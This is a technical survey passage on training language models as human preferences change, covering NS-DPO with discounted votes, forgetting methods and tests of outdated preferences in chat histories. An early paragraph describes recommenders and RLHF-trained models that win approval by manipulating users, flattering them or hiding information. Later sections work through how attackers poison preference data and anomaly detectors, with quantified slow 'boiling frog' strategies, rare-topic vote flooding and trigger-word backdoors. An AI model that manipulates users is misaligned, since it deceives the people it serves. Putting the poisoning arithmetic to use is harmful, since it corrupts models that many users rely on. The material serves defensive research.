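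Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will use clickbait, because clickbait wins attention immediately and loses trust only later. One that plans further ahead may not use it, but slower forms of manipulation increase reward only over a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of these problems, maximizing real-time reward over a long enough horizon always leads the AI to influence the person if the person, once changed, yields a higher average reward than they could unchanged.

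They liken standard RLHF to the final-reward objective because annotators judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins an annotator over by flattery or by hiding information scores as well as one that earns approval on its merits. Retraining on fresh votes won't necessarily correct this, since Bob, once converted, will vote for more conspiracy theories. A developer who gives recent votes more weight could even speed up this loop, because the last model's influence on voters would reach the next model sooner.

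All these results come from small constructed examples with known reward functions. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often chatbots change what their users want. Carroll and colleagues expect that acceptable compromises exist, since people without a theory of which wishes count still manage to help friends whose wishes change.

### A DPO loss that discounts old votes

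Son and colleagues choose to follow present preferences. In the terms of the table, they treat today's preferences as privileged, and once the model is in service, its later users get a model trained on preferences from their past. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), starts from a Bradley-Terry model in which the rewards depend on the time $t$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big).$$

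The developer has votes from periods $1$ to $T-1$ and wants the rewards at the present time, $T$. Estimating a separate reward function for every period would take far more data, and it would require a theory of how preferences move from one period to the next. Son and colleagues instead fit only the present rewards, $r(x,y,T)$. They use every vote as evidence about them but give older votes less weight. If vote $i$ dates from period $t_i$, its weight is $\gamma^{T-t_i-1}$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The newest votes have weight 1, those from the period before have weight $\gamma$, and so on. The loss for the reward is

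$$-\sum_i \gamma^{T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i},T) - r(x_i,y_{l,i},T)\big).$$

From here the derivation follows that of DPO, with the present rewards in place of fixed ones. With $s_\theta(y)$ as before for the rise in an answer's log-probability since the reference model, and $h_i = \beta\,[s_\theta(y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(y_{l,i})]$ for the gap between the two implied rewards, the NS-DPO loss is

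$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{T-t_i-1} \log \sigma(h_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, not for anyone's state of mind. The gradient, which determines how each vote changes the parameters, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta \sum_i \gamma^{T-t_i-1}\,\sigma(-h_i)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\big].$$

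The bracketed term sets the direction of the step, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-h_i)$ is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and the discount shrinks the step for old votes. If $\gamma = 0.95$, a vote 39 periods older than the newest has a weight of 0.135. When the model ranks that old pair wrongly by a gap of 2, the product of the two factors is $0.135 \times 0.88 = 0.12$, the same as for a new vote that the model already ranks correctly by a gap of 2. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, NS-DPO becomes ordinary DPO.

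Any guarantee for such a method needs some limit on drift, because old votes say nothing about preferences that can change without restriction. Son and colleagues limit the total. If $\theta^*_t$ denotes the best parameters for period $t$, they assume that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t \rVert_2 \le B_T$$

for a known number $B_T$. The drift can come in one jump or in many small steps, as long as the steps add up to no more than $B_T$. The theorem covers simplified models whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ parameters, apart from a normalizing term, with votes from every period and a reference model that explores the possible answers widely enough. It sets $1-\gamma = \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, so four times as much drift calls for half as long a memory.

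With that discount, the gap between the trained model's expected reward and the best possible reward has an upper bound that grows with the square root of the total drift and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of votes. Halving this bound therefore takes 16 times as many votes, compared with four times as many in similar results for fixed preferences. The guarantee also assumes that the total drift stays small relative to the amount of data. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, the total drift grows as fast as the number of votes, and collecting more votes no longer lowers the bound.

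### How long the memory lasts

Son and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.95$ in several of their experiments. If every period brings the same number of votes, the weights of all periods add up to

$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 20,$$

so the whole past counts for as much as 20 periods at full weight. This is the effective memory. It has no sharp edge, because the newest 20 periods carry only 64% of the total weight. A vote loses half its weight in 13 to 14 periods, and after 45 periods it counts for about a tenth of a new one ($0.95^{45} = 0.099$).

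A value of $\gamma$ means little unless the period length is given, because 0.95 gives a memory of 20 days with daily periods and 20 months with monthly ones.

Giving older votes less weight makes the average noisier, because it relies on fewer votes. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$ per period, the average is as noisy as an equal-weight average over the last $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma) = 39$ periods, however long the developer has been collecting votes. Discounting also gives an attacker's latest votes more influence.

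The discount depends only on a vote's age, so old votes about factual accuracy lose weight as fast as old votes about tone, although opinion about accuracy may never have changed. If nobody has rated a topic for 45 periods, the old votes on it affect the shared network a tenth as strongly as they once did, even though no newer vote contradicts them.

### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues had no preference dataset in which real people's judgments changed by a known amount, so they built several. They first used an artificial problem with 20 votes in each of 100 periods. The true preferences stayed fixed for 33 periods, rotated gradually for the next 33, and then stayed fixed. NS-DPO predicted current preferences with over 80% accuracy for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO was much less accurate.

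They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B language model on three datasets and measured reward accuracy, the share of unseen pairs for which the model's implied rewards ranked the right answer higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

The first dataset came from GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions on world affairs. Son and colleagues repeated the questions across 100 time periods, using American opinion for the first third and then moving gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. NS-DPO scored above 60% and ordinary DPO around 55%. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the change, hardly helped.

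Preferences in this dataset change because one country's respondents replace another's, not because anyone changes their mind. Whether to follow this composition drift depends on who will use the model. If a developer's product spread from the United States to Germany, it would still have American users, and a model trained with less weight on their votes would serve them worse.

Son and colleagues labeled answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several candidate answers, using two existing reward models, PairRM for the earlier periods and ArmoRM for the later ones. They varied the date of the switch and the share of pairs that the two models labeled differently. When that share was high and the switch came late, NS-DPO beat DPO by up to 20 points.

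The discount explains much of that gain. If the switch comes at period 81 of 100, the new labels make up 20% of the data, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. NS-DPO with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives the new labels 65% of the weight. They need 14 periods to reach a majority, so if the switch had come in the last 13 periods, NS-DPO with this discount would still have mostly learned the old labels.

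The third dataset used prompts from a collection that Anthropic had built to train models to be harmless. The labels moved from a reward for helpfulness to a reward for safety. These conflict when, for example, someone asks how to rob a shop. With a gradual change, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points. (As printed, the formula for the middle periods jumps to safety and drifts back to helpfulness, which is presumably a misprint.)

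For the sudden changes in this dataset, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch. Their formula for a switch at period $t_{cp}$ is $\gamma = 1 - \log(100)/(100 - t_{cp})$. With a natural logarithm, it gives about 0.77 for a switch at period 80, and votes from before a switch count for at most a hundredth of a new vote. A developer with real data would not know the date, so these results show only what a well-chosen discount can do. The artificial problem and the other two datasets are better evidence of what a developer would achieve without knowing the date, since the discount there did not depend on it.

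When the UltraFeedback labels never changed, NS-DPO did as well as DPO. Son and colleagues conclude that the discount is harmless when drift is too small to matter. This is encouraging, but a small loss could have gone undetected. A discount of 0.95 leaves 10,000 training votes with the statistical value of fewer than 4,000, and each score on a test set of 500 pairs is uncertain by about 2 points.

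Because the drift was simulated, the newest labels in all these tests were correct by construction, which real recent votes need not be.

### Windows and restarts

Discounting is one of three standard ways to forget old data. The second, a sliding window, gives equal weight to the last $n$ votes or periods and drops everything older. The third, a restart, discards all past data, either on a schedule or when a test detects a change. All three are well studied in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The exponential weights in NS-DPO follow a method from *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019).

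The example of the short and long answers from the first section shows most clearly how these methods differ. Suppose the pooled preference for the short answer has been 65% for 100 periods and suddenly drops to 45%. With only this prompt to learn from, each method estimates the preference as the weighted share of votes for the short answer. The model's behaviour reverses when the estimate falls below 50%. A window of 39 periods is a fair comparison for a discount of 0.95 because the two estimates are equally noisy.

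| Method | Time until the estimate falls below 50% | Share of weight on old votes 40 periods after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | About 300 periods | 71% |
| Discount of 0.95 | About 27 periods | 13% |
| Window of 39 periods | 30 periods | None |
| Restart at the moment of the drop | 1 period, from that period's votes alone | None |

The discounted estimate crosses 50% slightly sooner, but the windowed estimate stops using old votes sooner. Both methods use votes with an average age of 19 periods, so if the preference instead fell steadily by half a point per period, both estimates would be about 10 points too high.

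Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed both methods for sudden changes. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound on the number of wrong picks by a discounting learner over $T$ rounds with $\Upsilon$ changes is

$$T(1-\gamma) + \frac{\Upsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The term $T(1-\gamma)$ is the loss from noise, which grows as memory gets shorter, while the other term is the loss from stale data after each change, which grows as memory gets longer. Their sum is smallest when the memory, $1/(1-\gamma)$, equals $\sqrt{T/\Upsilon}$, which is 50 rounds for four changes in 10,000. Garivier and Moulines obtained a slightly better bound for the window, and both methods came within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

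*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) covers rewards that depend on a set of changing parameters. It reports that the original versions of all three methods have the same order of regret after a gap in the earlier proofs is corrected. Each method also requires the total drift to be known in advance, as the NS-DPO theorem does. Later methods avoid this requirement by learning the amount of drift or by restarting when a detector finds too much of it. One method with such a detector achieves the best possible order of regret, but Wang and colleagues note that gradual weighting often works better in practice when the drift is gradual.

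NS-DPO did well against a windowed version of DPO for a similar reason. In the artificial problem, the best window was 33 periods, which fits inside the final stretch of fixed preferences. Windows that extended past that stretch included conflicting votes, and training with a window of 10 was slower because it left out so much data. The discount reached the same accuracy in fewer training steps and was less sensitive to its setting. The window and the discount have similar errors in theory, but a developer who doesn't know when preferences changed doesn't need to set the discount as precisely as the window.

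Restarts depend on recognizing a change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent which corrects itself at its first error after each of $K$ switches makes on the order of $K$ mistakes. An agent that never uses feedback on its actions can be wrong in a fixed fraction of all rounds. With two actions and one switch at a random time, its best plan is to change actions halfway through, and it is still wrong about a quarter of the time. But the proof assumes that feedback reveals the right action without error. If people depart from their usual answer 20% of the time, an agent that restarted at every contradiction would restart about once every five votes, even if no preference changed.

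A model can sometimes learn new preferences without forgetting old ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 1,500 user interactions, introducing a new preference every 500. The model learned each preference and kept the earlier ones because the three were compatible. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models continue to learn, concludes that when preferences change, the main difficulty is conflict between old and new ones, more than forgetting. It describes methods that retrieve older preferences when the context calls for them, instead of applying a single discount to them. Such a method could suit preferences that vary with the season or the country, because old votes remain useful in those cases.

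### Outdated preferences in a conversation history

A chatbot can also follow changing preferences without retraining, by reading its earlier conversations with the user. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability by including the whole history in the prompt. The results show how easily a model can rely on a preference the user no longer holds. Because the model's parameters stay fixed, the test doesn't measure how well NS-DPO or any other training method follows change.

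A program generates the histories, one for each of 360 simulated users. Each history covers six months of conversation, and the average length is about 163,000 tokens (word fragments). Some life events change a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without saying what has changed. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks. Later the model has to choose among five answers to a new question from her. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong answers usually fits the old preference.

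Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to decide how often life events should change preferences. Participants named an event they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement is probably ordinary inconsistency, but the survey followed the same people for much longer than the retests of chatbot answers did.

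Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% on 4,245 questions. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history, which removed questions with an obvious right answer.

If errors fell evenly on the four wrong answers, the outdated answer would account for 25% of them. It accounted for 29.2% on average, and for more than 25% in every model. Accuracy was also 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both differences are consistent but small, so most of the errors must have other causes, and the models often failed to identify preferences that had never changed.

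In a smaller test, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences with only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, slightly less than with the full history, so long prompts were not the obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. People could often infer the change without such a sentence. For 52 of 60 questions, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference after seeing the old one and what the user had said about the event.

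When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the ten most recent turns of the history, its score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8%. Searching the history for the turns most similar to the question did no better, because a conversation about a promotion or a diagnosis rarely mentions the preference it changes.

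## Why small steps can work: the arithmetic of gradual poisoning

A developer who discounts old votes wants the model to follow recent ones, but an attacker can supply some of those votes. Security researchers studied the same problem earlier in software that monitors computer networks for attacks. Because normal traffic changes, this software has to keep learning what it looks like from new data, and an attacker can send some of that data.

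### Boiling frog attacks

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The detector monitors the links of a backbone network, which carries traffic over long distances. Traffic on these links tends to rise and fall together, so a few shared patterns account for most of the variation. The detector finds these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions in which data vary most. It then subtracts the part of each new measurement that the patterns explain and raises an alarm if the remainder is large.

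Operators typically retrain this detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it flagged. The attacker in the study cannot delay or delete other people's traffic, but can add harmless extra traffic, called chaff, along the route the flood will later take. The chaff makes traffic on that route more variable. PCA then treats variation along the route as one of the normal patterns, so the flood leaves a smaller remainder and may not raise an alarm.

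*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier summary of the work, gives figures for Abilene, a backbone network with 12 access points. Without chaff, the detector missed 4% of floods. A week of chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by 4% on average doubled the miss rate, and a 10% rise brought it to 24%. Chaff was most efficient when the attacker added it only while the link was busier than average, and added more the busier it was.

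The researchers call the slow version of the attack Boiling Frog, after the folk tale in which a frog stays in a pot because the water heats up gradually. The attacker adds a little chaff in the first week, and the detector accepts it and is retrained on it. The retrained detector then rates the second week's larger dose as less unusual than the original detector would have. When traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

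Three weekly rises of 5% compound to about 16%, so this result doesn't by itself show that the slow attack needs less chaff than a one-week attack. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) compares the two and reports that the slow attack needs much less chaff and takes only moderately longer.

### How far an attacker can drag an average

The PCA results come from one network and one detector. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a detector simple enough to analyze exactly. It stores the average $c$ of $n$ past data points and accepts a new point $x$ if $x$ lies within a distance $r$ of $c$. Each accepted point updates the average. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point $A$ that lies outside this radius. They know everything about the detector and can add points, but cannot alter existing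 ones.

Let $a$ be the direction from the original average $c_0$ towards $A$, as a vector of length 1. After $i$ attack points, the displacement is the distance the average has moved in that direction, measured in radii:

$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r}.$$

The attacker's best move is to place each new point as far towards $A$ as the detector will accept, at $c_i + ra$. The detector would reject a point farther out, and a point closer to $c_i$ would move the average less.

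If the detector remembers everything and weights all points equally, the first attack point is one of $n+1$ and moves the average by $1/(n+1)$ of a radius. The next one moves it by $1/(n+2)$, and so on. The displacement is therefore

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Each attack point moves the average less than the one before, because the detector has more data by then. To reach a displacement $D$, the attacker needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ points, a number that grows exponentially with $D$.

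A detector that has to follow honest change can't keep everything at equal weight. In the simplest forgetting rule that Kloft and Laskov analyse, each new point gets a fixed weight of $1/n$:

$$c_{i+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)c_i + \frac{1}{n}x_{i+1}.$$

This is a discount of $\gamma = 1 - 1/n$ per point, the same kind of weighting that NS-DPO applies to votes. Every attack point now moves the average by $1/n$ of a radius, no matter how many came before it, so $D_i = i/n$. If the detector instead keeps $n$ points and replaces one at random each time, $D_i = i/n$ holds on average.

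Kloft and Laskov argue, without a separate proof, that their pessimistic conclusion also holds for an ordinary sliding window. Working through that case suggests that the window's average is even easier to move, because the first points discarded are all honest ones that were holding it in place. The table compares the three kinds of memory for $n = 1{,}000$, assuming that the honest points the sliding window discards lie at the original average.

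| Memory | Attack points for 0.18 radii | Attack points for 3 radii |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, equally weighted | At least 198 | At least 19,086 |
| Fixed weight of 1/1,000 for each new point | 180 | 3,000 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 points | About 166 | About 1,670 |

Forgetting greatly reduces the number of poisoned points needed to reach a distant target, but makes little difference for a near one. The targets in Kloft and Laskov's own tests were near. They used 2,950 normal requests to a web server and 20 kinds of real attack, all of which lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary. When the attacker controlled all new data, a detector trained on 250 requests accepted each attack after the attacker had replaced at most 35% of those requests. The average moved at a steady rate, about half as fast as $i/n$, even though the detector discarded the stored point most similar to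 each new one, a rule that might seem to preserve variety.

### Honest data that pull the other way

In all these calculations, the attacker supplies every new point. If only a fraction $\nu$ of new points come from the attacker, the rest pull the average back. With the fixed-weight rule, an attack point moves the average forward by $1/n$ of a radius. An honest point, which on average lies at the original centre, moves it back by $D/n$. The expected change with each new point is therefore

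$$\frac{\nu - (1-\nu)D}{n}.$$

This becomes zero at $D = \nu/(1-\nu)$. The honest points pull the average back more strongly the further it moves, and at this displacement they exactly cancel the attacker's influence. A 5% share can never produce an expected displacement of more than 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. An expected displacement of three radii would need a 75% share.

Kloft and Laskov also give the expected displacement after $i$ new points, where $i$ now counts honest points too:

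$$E(D_i) = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The memory $n$ affects only the part in brackets, so it changes how fast the average approaches the limit but not the limit itself. With a 5% share and $n = 1{,}000$, the average covers 95% of the distance to the limit after about 3,150 new points. If the detector started with 1,000 points and kept everything at equal weight, the forces would balance at the same limit, but covering 95% of the distance would take about 22,400 new points. Forgetting therefore helps an attacker who has limited time, but it does not increase what a permanent attacker with a fixed share can eventually achieve.

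The theorem assumes that honest points are independent draws from a fixed distribution centred on the original average. This assumption is awkward because the detector forgets old data in order to follow changes in honest data. If honest data drifted towards the attacker's target, the drift itself would move the average closer to that target. The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the detector's exact state at every moment. Few real attackers do, so in this respect the result probably overstates the danger.

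Another assumption is that the detector accepts every honest point, even after the average has moved. In practice, the accepted region moves with the average, and the detector starts to reject honest points on the far side. Those points no longer pull the average back, and the attacker's share of the accepted points rises. If the detector rejected half of all honest points, an attacker who supplied 5% of incoming data would account for 9.5% of accepted data. The average would then move further, and the detector would reject still more honest points.

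Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false-alarm rate, which is the fraction of honest points that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector and temporarily stops updating it. Under this rule, and if honest points are spread symmetrically around their centre, the expected displacement stays below

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

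With $\nu = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 0.5\%$, the bound is 0.058 radii, slightly above the 0.053 that applies when the detector accepts all honest points. This protection requires a safe version to restore and enough known honest data to measure the false-alarm rate. While updating is off, the detector also cannot adapt to changes in the honest data.

The predictions held up well on the web requests. Rearranging $D = \nu/(1-\nu)$ gives $\nu = D/(1+D)$, the smallest share of the data an attacker needs to reach a given displacement. For the 20 attacks, this critical share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov simulated the most distant attack, predicted to need 15.2%, and it succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. On a busy website, 15% of all traffic is a lot to generate, but 5% of the votes on a chatbot's answers to one kind of question may be only a handful.

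### Applying the arithmetic to votes

The following figures for preference votes are an illustration, not a published theorem. Unlike a data point, a vote doesn't have to stay within a radius, because a single vote for either answer is always plausible. The attacker also can't place votes further out as the average moves, as they can with data points, because no vote can favour an answer by more than 100%.

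Suppose honest people prefer one of two answers with probability $p$, and an attacker who supplies a share $\nu$ of the votes always chooses that answer. The pooled preference becomes

$$(1-\nu)p + \nu.$$

When the attacker's share is 5%, an even split of 50% becomes 52.5%, a reward gap of 0.10 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the attacker keeps up that share indefinitely, the pooled preference ends up at 52.5% whatever the discount. As with the detector, memory affects only how quickly it gets there.

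Under the assumptions used for the short and long answers in the first section, including $\beta = 0.1$, even a gap as small as 0.10 would make the optimized model choose the attacker's answer 73% of the time. The attacker's task is easy here because honest opinion is evenly divided. If honest people preferred the other answer 65% of the time, the attacker would need about 23% of the votes to bring the pool to an even split.

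A discount matters more when the attack is short. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 periods of equal size, the last five periods carry about 23% of the total weight, compared with 5% when all votes count equally. Suppose an attacker supplies 20% of the votes in those five periods and none before. The attacker's votes then carry 1% of the total weight without a discount and 4.6% with one. To have the same effect without a discount, the attacker would have to supply 91% of the votes in those five periods.

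The discount also makes the false votes lose weight faster once the attack stops. But for about 36 periods afterward, those five periods still carry more weight in the discounted data than in the equally weighted data, so the developer who follows recent votes is worse off. If the periods are months, that is three years, during which people will have used the altered model and voted on its answers.

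Going slowly gives the attacker somewhat less influence but makes the attack harder to notice. Consider an attacker who raises their share of the votes from 0.5% to 5% over ten periods, in steps of half a percentage point. With a discount of 0.95 per period and a long history of earlier votes, the false votes end up with about 1.2% of the total weight. An attacker who took a 5% share in all ten periods would have 2.0%. The gradual attacker uses only 55% as many false votes, though, and each counts for slightly more on average because most of them are recent.

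An attacker needs small steps only if each period brings enough votes to reveal a sudden change. With 10,000 votes a period and honest opinion evenly divided, the difference between two neighbouring periods is uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points. An attacker who suddenly supplies 5% of the votes shifts the result by 2.5 points, which a developer could notice, while each gradual step shifts it by only a quarter of a point. With 1,000 votes a period, as in the first section's example of gradual drift, even the sudden attack would be hard to distinguish from noise.

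### Rare topics

A small share of all votes can be a large share of the votes on one topic. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 honest votes, and the 100 about a rarely discussed medicine are split evenly between two answers. If an attacker adds 500 false votes for one answer, those votes make up less than 5% of the whole dataset but 83% of the votes on that topic. That answer's share of the topic's votes rises from 50% to 91.7%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.40.

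Spread over 50 weeks, this attack requires ten false votes a week. About two honest votes on the topic would arrive each week, too few to give a meaningful weekly percentage. But the false votes would raise the weekly total on the topic sixfold, so a developer who counted votes by topic could notice the attack without knowing what people really prefer.

Discounting old votes makes rare topics especially easy to poison. Suppose a topic has 100 honest votes, evenly split and all 45 periods old when the attacker starts. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each counts for about a tenth of a new vote, so together they weigh about as much as ten new votes. Ten new false votes then move the preference to 75%, compared with 54.5% if all votes counted equally.

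| Attack, starting from an even split | Pooled preference | Reward gap | Attacker's answer after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of votes in every period | 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% |
| 20% of votes in the last five of 100 periods, equal weights | 50.5% | 0.02 | 55% |
| The same votes with $\gamma = 0.95$ | 52.3% | 0.09 | 71% |
| 10 false votes against 100 honest ones, equal weights | 54.5% | 0.18 | 86% |
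| The same votes with $\gamma = 0.95$ and honest votes 45 periods old | 75% | 1.10 | Over 99.9% |
| 500 false votes against 100 honest ones, equal weights | 91.7% | 2.40 | Over 99.9% |

These calculations make the same simplifications as the earlier example of short and long answers. A real network doesn't learn about each topic separately, so honest votes about other medicines might counteract the false ones, or the false votes might also affect answers about those medicines. The table is therefore a better guide to which situations are dangerous than to how a particular model would behave.

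### Water-plant detectors

Some experiments suggest that slow poisoning is much harder than the formulas imply. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, attacked detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and factories. Their data came from a small working water-treatment plant built for security research in Singapore. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and tries to reconstruct them. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs too much from the readings. Operators retrain such detectors regularly because pumps, sensors and flows change over time.

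In the paper's scenario, the attacker has taken over a sensor and wants, for example, to make a full tank overflow by reporting a low water level. The detector retrains only on readings that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to work in steps. One of the two attack algorithms starts from a normal signal and moves part of the way towards the false one. It then retrains the detector and checks for alarms. If there are none, it keeps the new sample and moves further from there; otherwise, it tries a smaller step. The other algorithm calculates which change to the training data would most reduce the detector's error on the planned attack.

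Kravchik and Shabtai tried this on ten attacks recorded at the plant, and none worked at full size. After they reduced the false readings, four attacks escaped detection. One of these needed no poisoning, because its error was already below the alarm threshold, and it failed when they lowered the threshold. The other three, reduced to between about a third and 70% of their original size, needed only one or two poisoned samples. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped all three, even at the smallest size tested. In tests on artificial signals, the largest successful attacks needed more poisoned samples than there were original training samples.

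The researchers concluded that these detectors are hard to manipulate because physical data have a strong internal structure. For example, a tank's water level must be consistent with the flow into it. A poisoned sample that trains the detector to accept a false level can also make it raise false alarms on normal readings, which would expose the attack.

A later study by the same two researchers and a colleague, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), had less reassuring results. It tested seven sensor attacks based on recordings from the same plant. When the detector processed two consecutive readings at a time, the step-by-step algorithm succeeded on all seven attacks, using 1 to 11 poisoned samples. It succeeded on six when the detector processed 30 readings at a time, but needed 5 to 39 samples.

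Extra sensors no longer gave reliable protection. In 2020, two of the attacks failed when the detector modelled four particular sensors, but they succeeded in 2021 against a detector that modelled the same four. The two studies prepared their data differently, which may explain much of the change. In 2020, the researchers used the false readings as recorded, some far outside the normal range. In 2021, they simulated the attacks by altering normal data, because the recordings didn't include the true sensor values during the attacks. The detectors and their training also differed in some details, so the results don't show which change mattered most.

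Neither study attacked a working plant, and both gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector. The 2021 paper reports that, with unlimited time, the algorithms could make the detector accept any artificial signal its output layer could reproduce. The researchers consider unlimited time unrealistic because they expect normal changes in the plant to wash out old poison and a human operator to be more likely to notice a long attack.

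### When gradual attacks fail

A gradual attack fails if honest data pull the model back as fast as the attacker moves it. In Kloft and Laskov's formula, where $\nu$ is the attacker's share of the data, this happens whenever the target lies beyond $\nu/(1-\nu)$, no matter how long the attack lasts. This limit is less useful for preference data because the relevant share is the attacker's share of votes on their chosen topic, which can be far larger than their share of all votes.

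An attack can also fail because no sequence of acceptable steps leads to the target. The water-plant detector's alarm threshold limits the size of each step. When Kravchik and colleagues lowered it, attacks needed more samples, and many failed. Using two detectors together made attacks even harder. On one artificial signal, poisoning either detector alone took five or eight samples, while poisoning both took 62.

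How a system summarizes its data also matters. PCA finds the directions with the greatest variance, and a few extreme measurements can greatly increase variance. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore replaced variance with a measure of spread based on medians, which extreme values affect much less. Chaff then had little effect on the detector, and performance on clean traffic hardly changed. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later account by several of the same researchers, reports that the modified detector also raised fewer false alarms than the original when both had learned from poisoned traffic.

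These obstacles don't carry over easily to votes. A false vote picks one of the same two answers as an honest vote, so a method that discounts extreme values can't single it out unless the developer first groups the votes by person, topic or period. Votes also aren't physically linked to one another, as a water level is to an inflow. Someone who prefers a long answer to one question can reasonably prefer a short answer to another, so a false vote need not contradict anything else in the data.

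## What attacks on preference data have shown

Spammers have tried to mistrain Gmail's spam filter through its feedback buttons. Users can report that a message marked as spam is not spam, and these reports influence the filter's training. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes advanced spammer groups that regularly reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. They made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

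These attempts were bursts. A slow campaign that added a few false reports a day would be much less likely to appear in such a count, so we can't tell from it whether anyone has tried one. Bursztein also doesn't report how much the four attempts changed the filter.

The spammers had the advantage of being able to write a message, send it to an account they controlled and then vote on it, whereas chatbot users vote on text that the model wrote. Otherwise their positions are similar, because anyone with an account can vote. Buying more accounts is not difficult. Bursztein describes active black markets in accounts and internet addresses.

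### Early attacks on preference datasets

Much of the early research on language models gave the attacker more access than that. In RankPoison, an attack that Wang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, a dishonest annotator reverses selected preference labels so that the trained model writes unusually long answers whenever a prompt starts with a particular trigger word. Researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes this attack alongside PoisonBench (Fu and colleagues, 2024), which tests how vulnerable models are to poisoned preference data. Models often responded to variations of a trigger that were not in their training data, so searching the data for one fixed word would not reveal every trigger that works.

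In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could add new preference pairs, and further training rounds amplified the attack's effect. Those rounds repeatedly optimized the model against the same poisoned rewards without collecting new votes on each new model, so they are not an example of gradual poisoning.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, describes how such amplification can happen. A poisoned reward model scores the generator's outputs, training shifts the generator towards outputs that score well, and the reward model then scores the new outputs. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such loop. Retraining on users' votes creates a different loop, in which users judge the outputs of each retrained model. This loop would amplify the poison only if honest users also rewarded the planted behaviour or failed to vote against it.

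### Why one reversed vote has a fixed effect

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) worked out how the effects of separate false votes combine in a simplified version of DPO, which the experiments above don't explain. They assume a log-linear model, in which each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed feature vector $\psi(x,y)$ of length at most 1, and the answer's log-probability is $\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)$ minus a normalizing term. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$.

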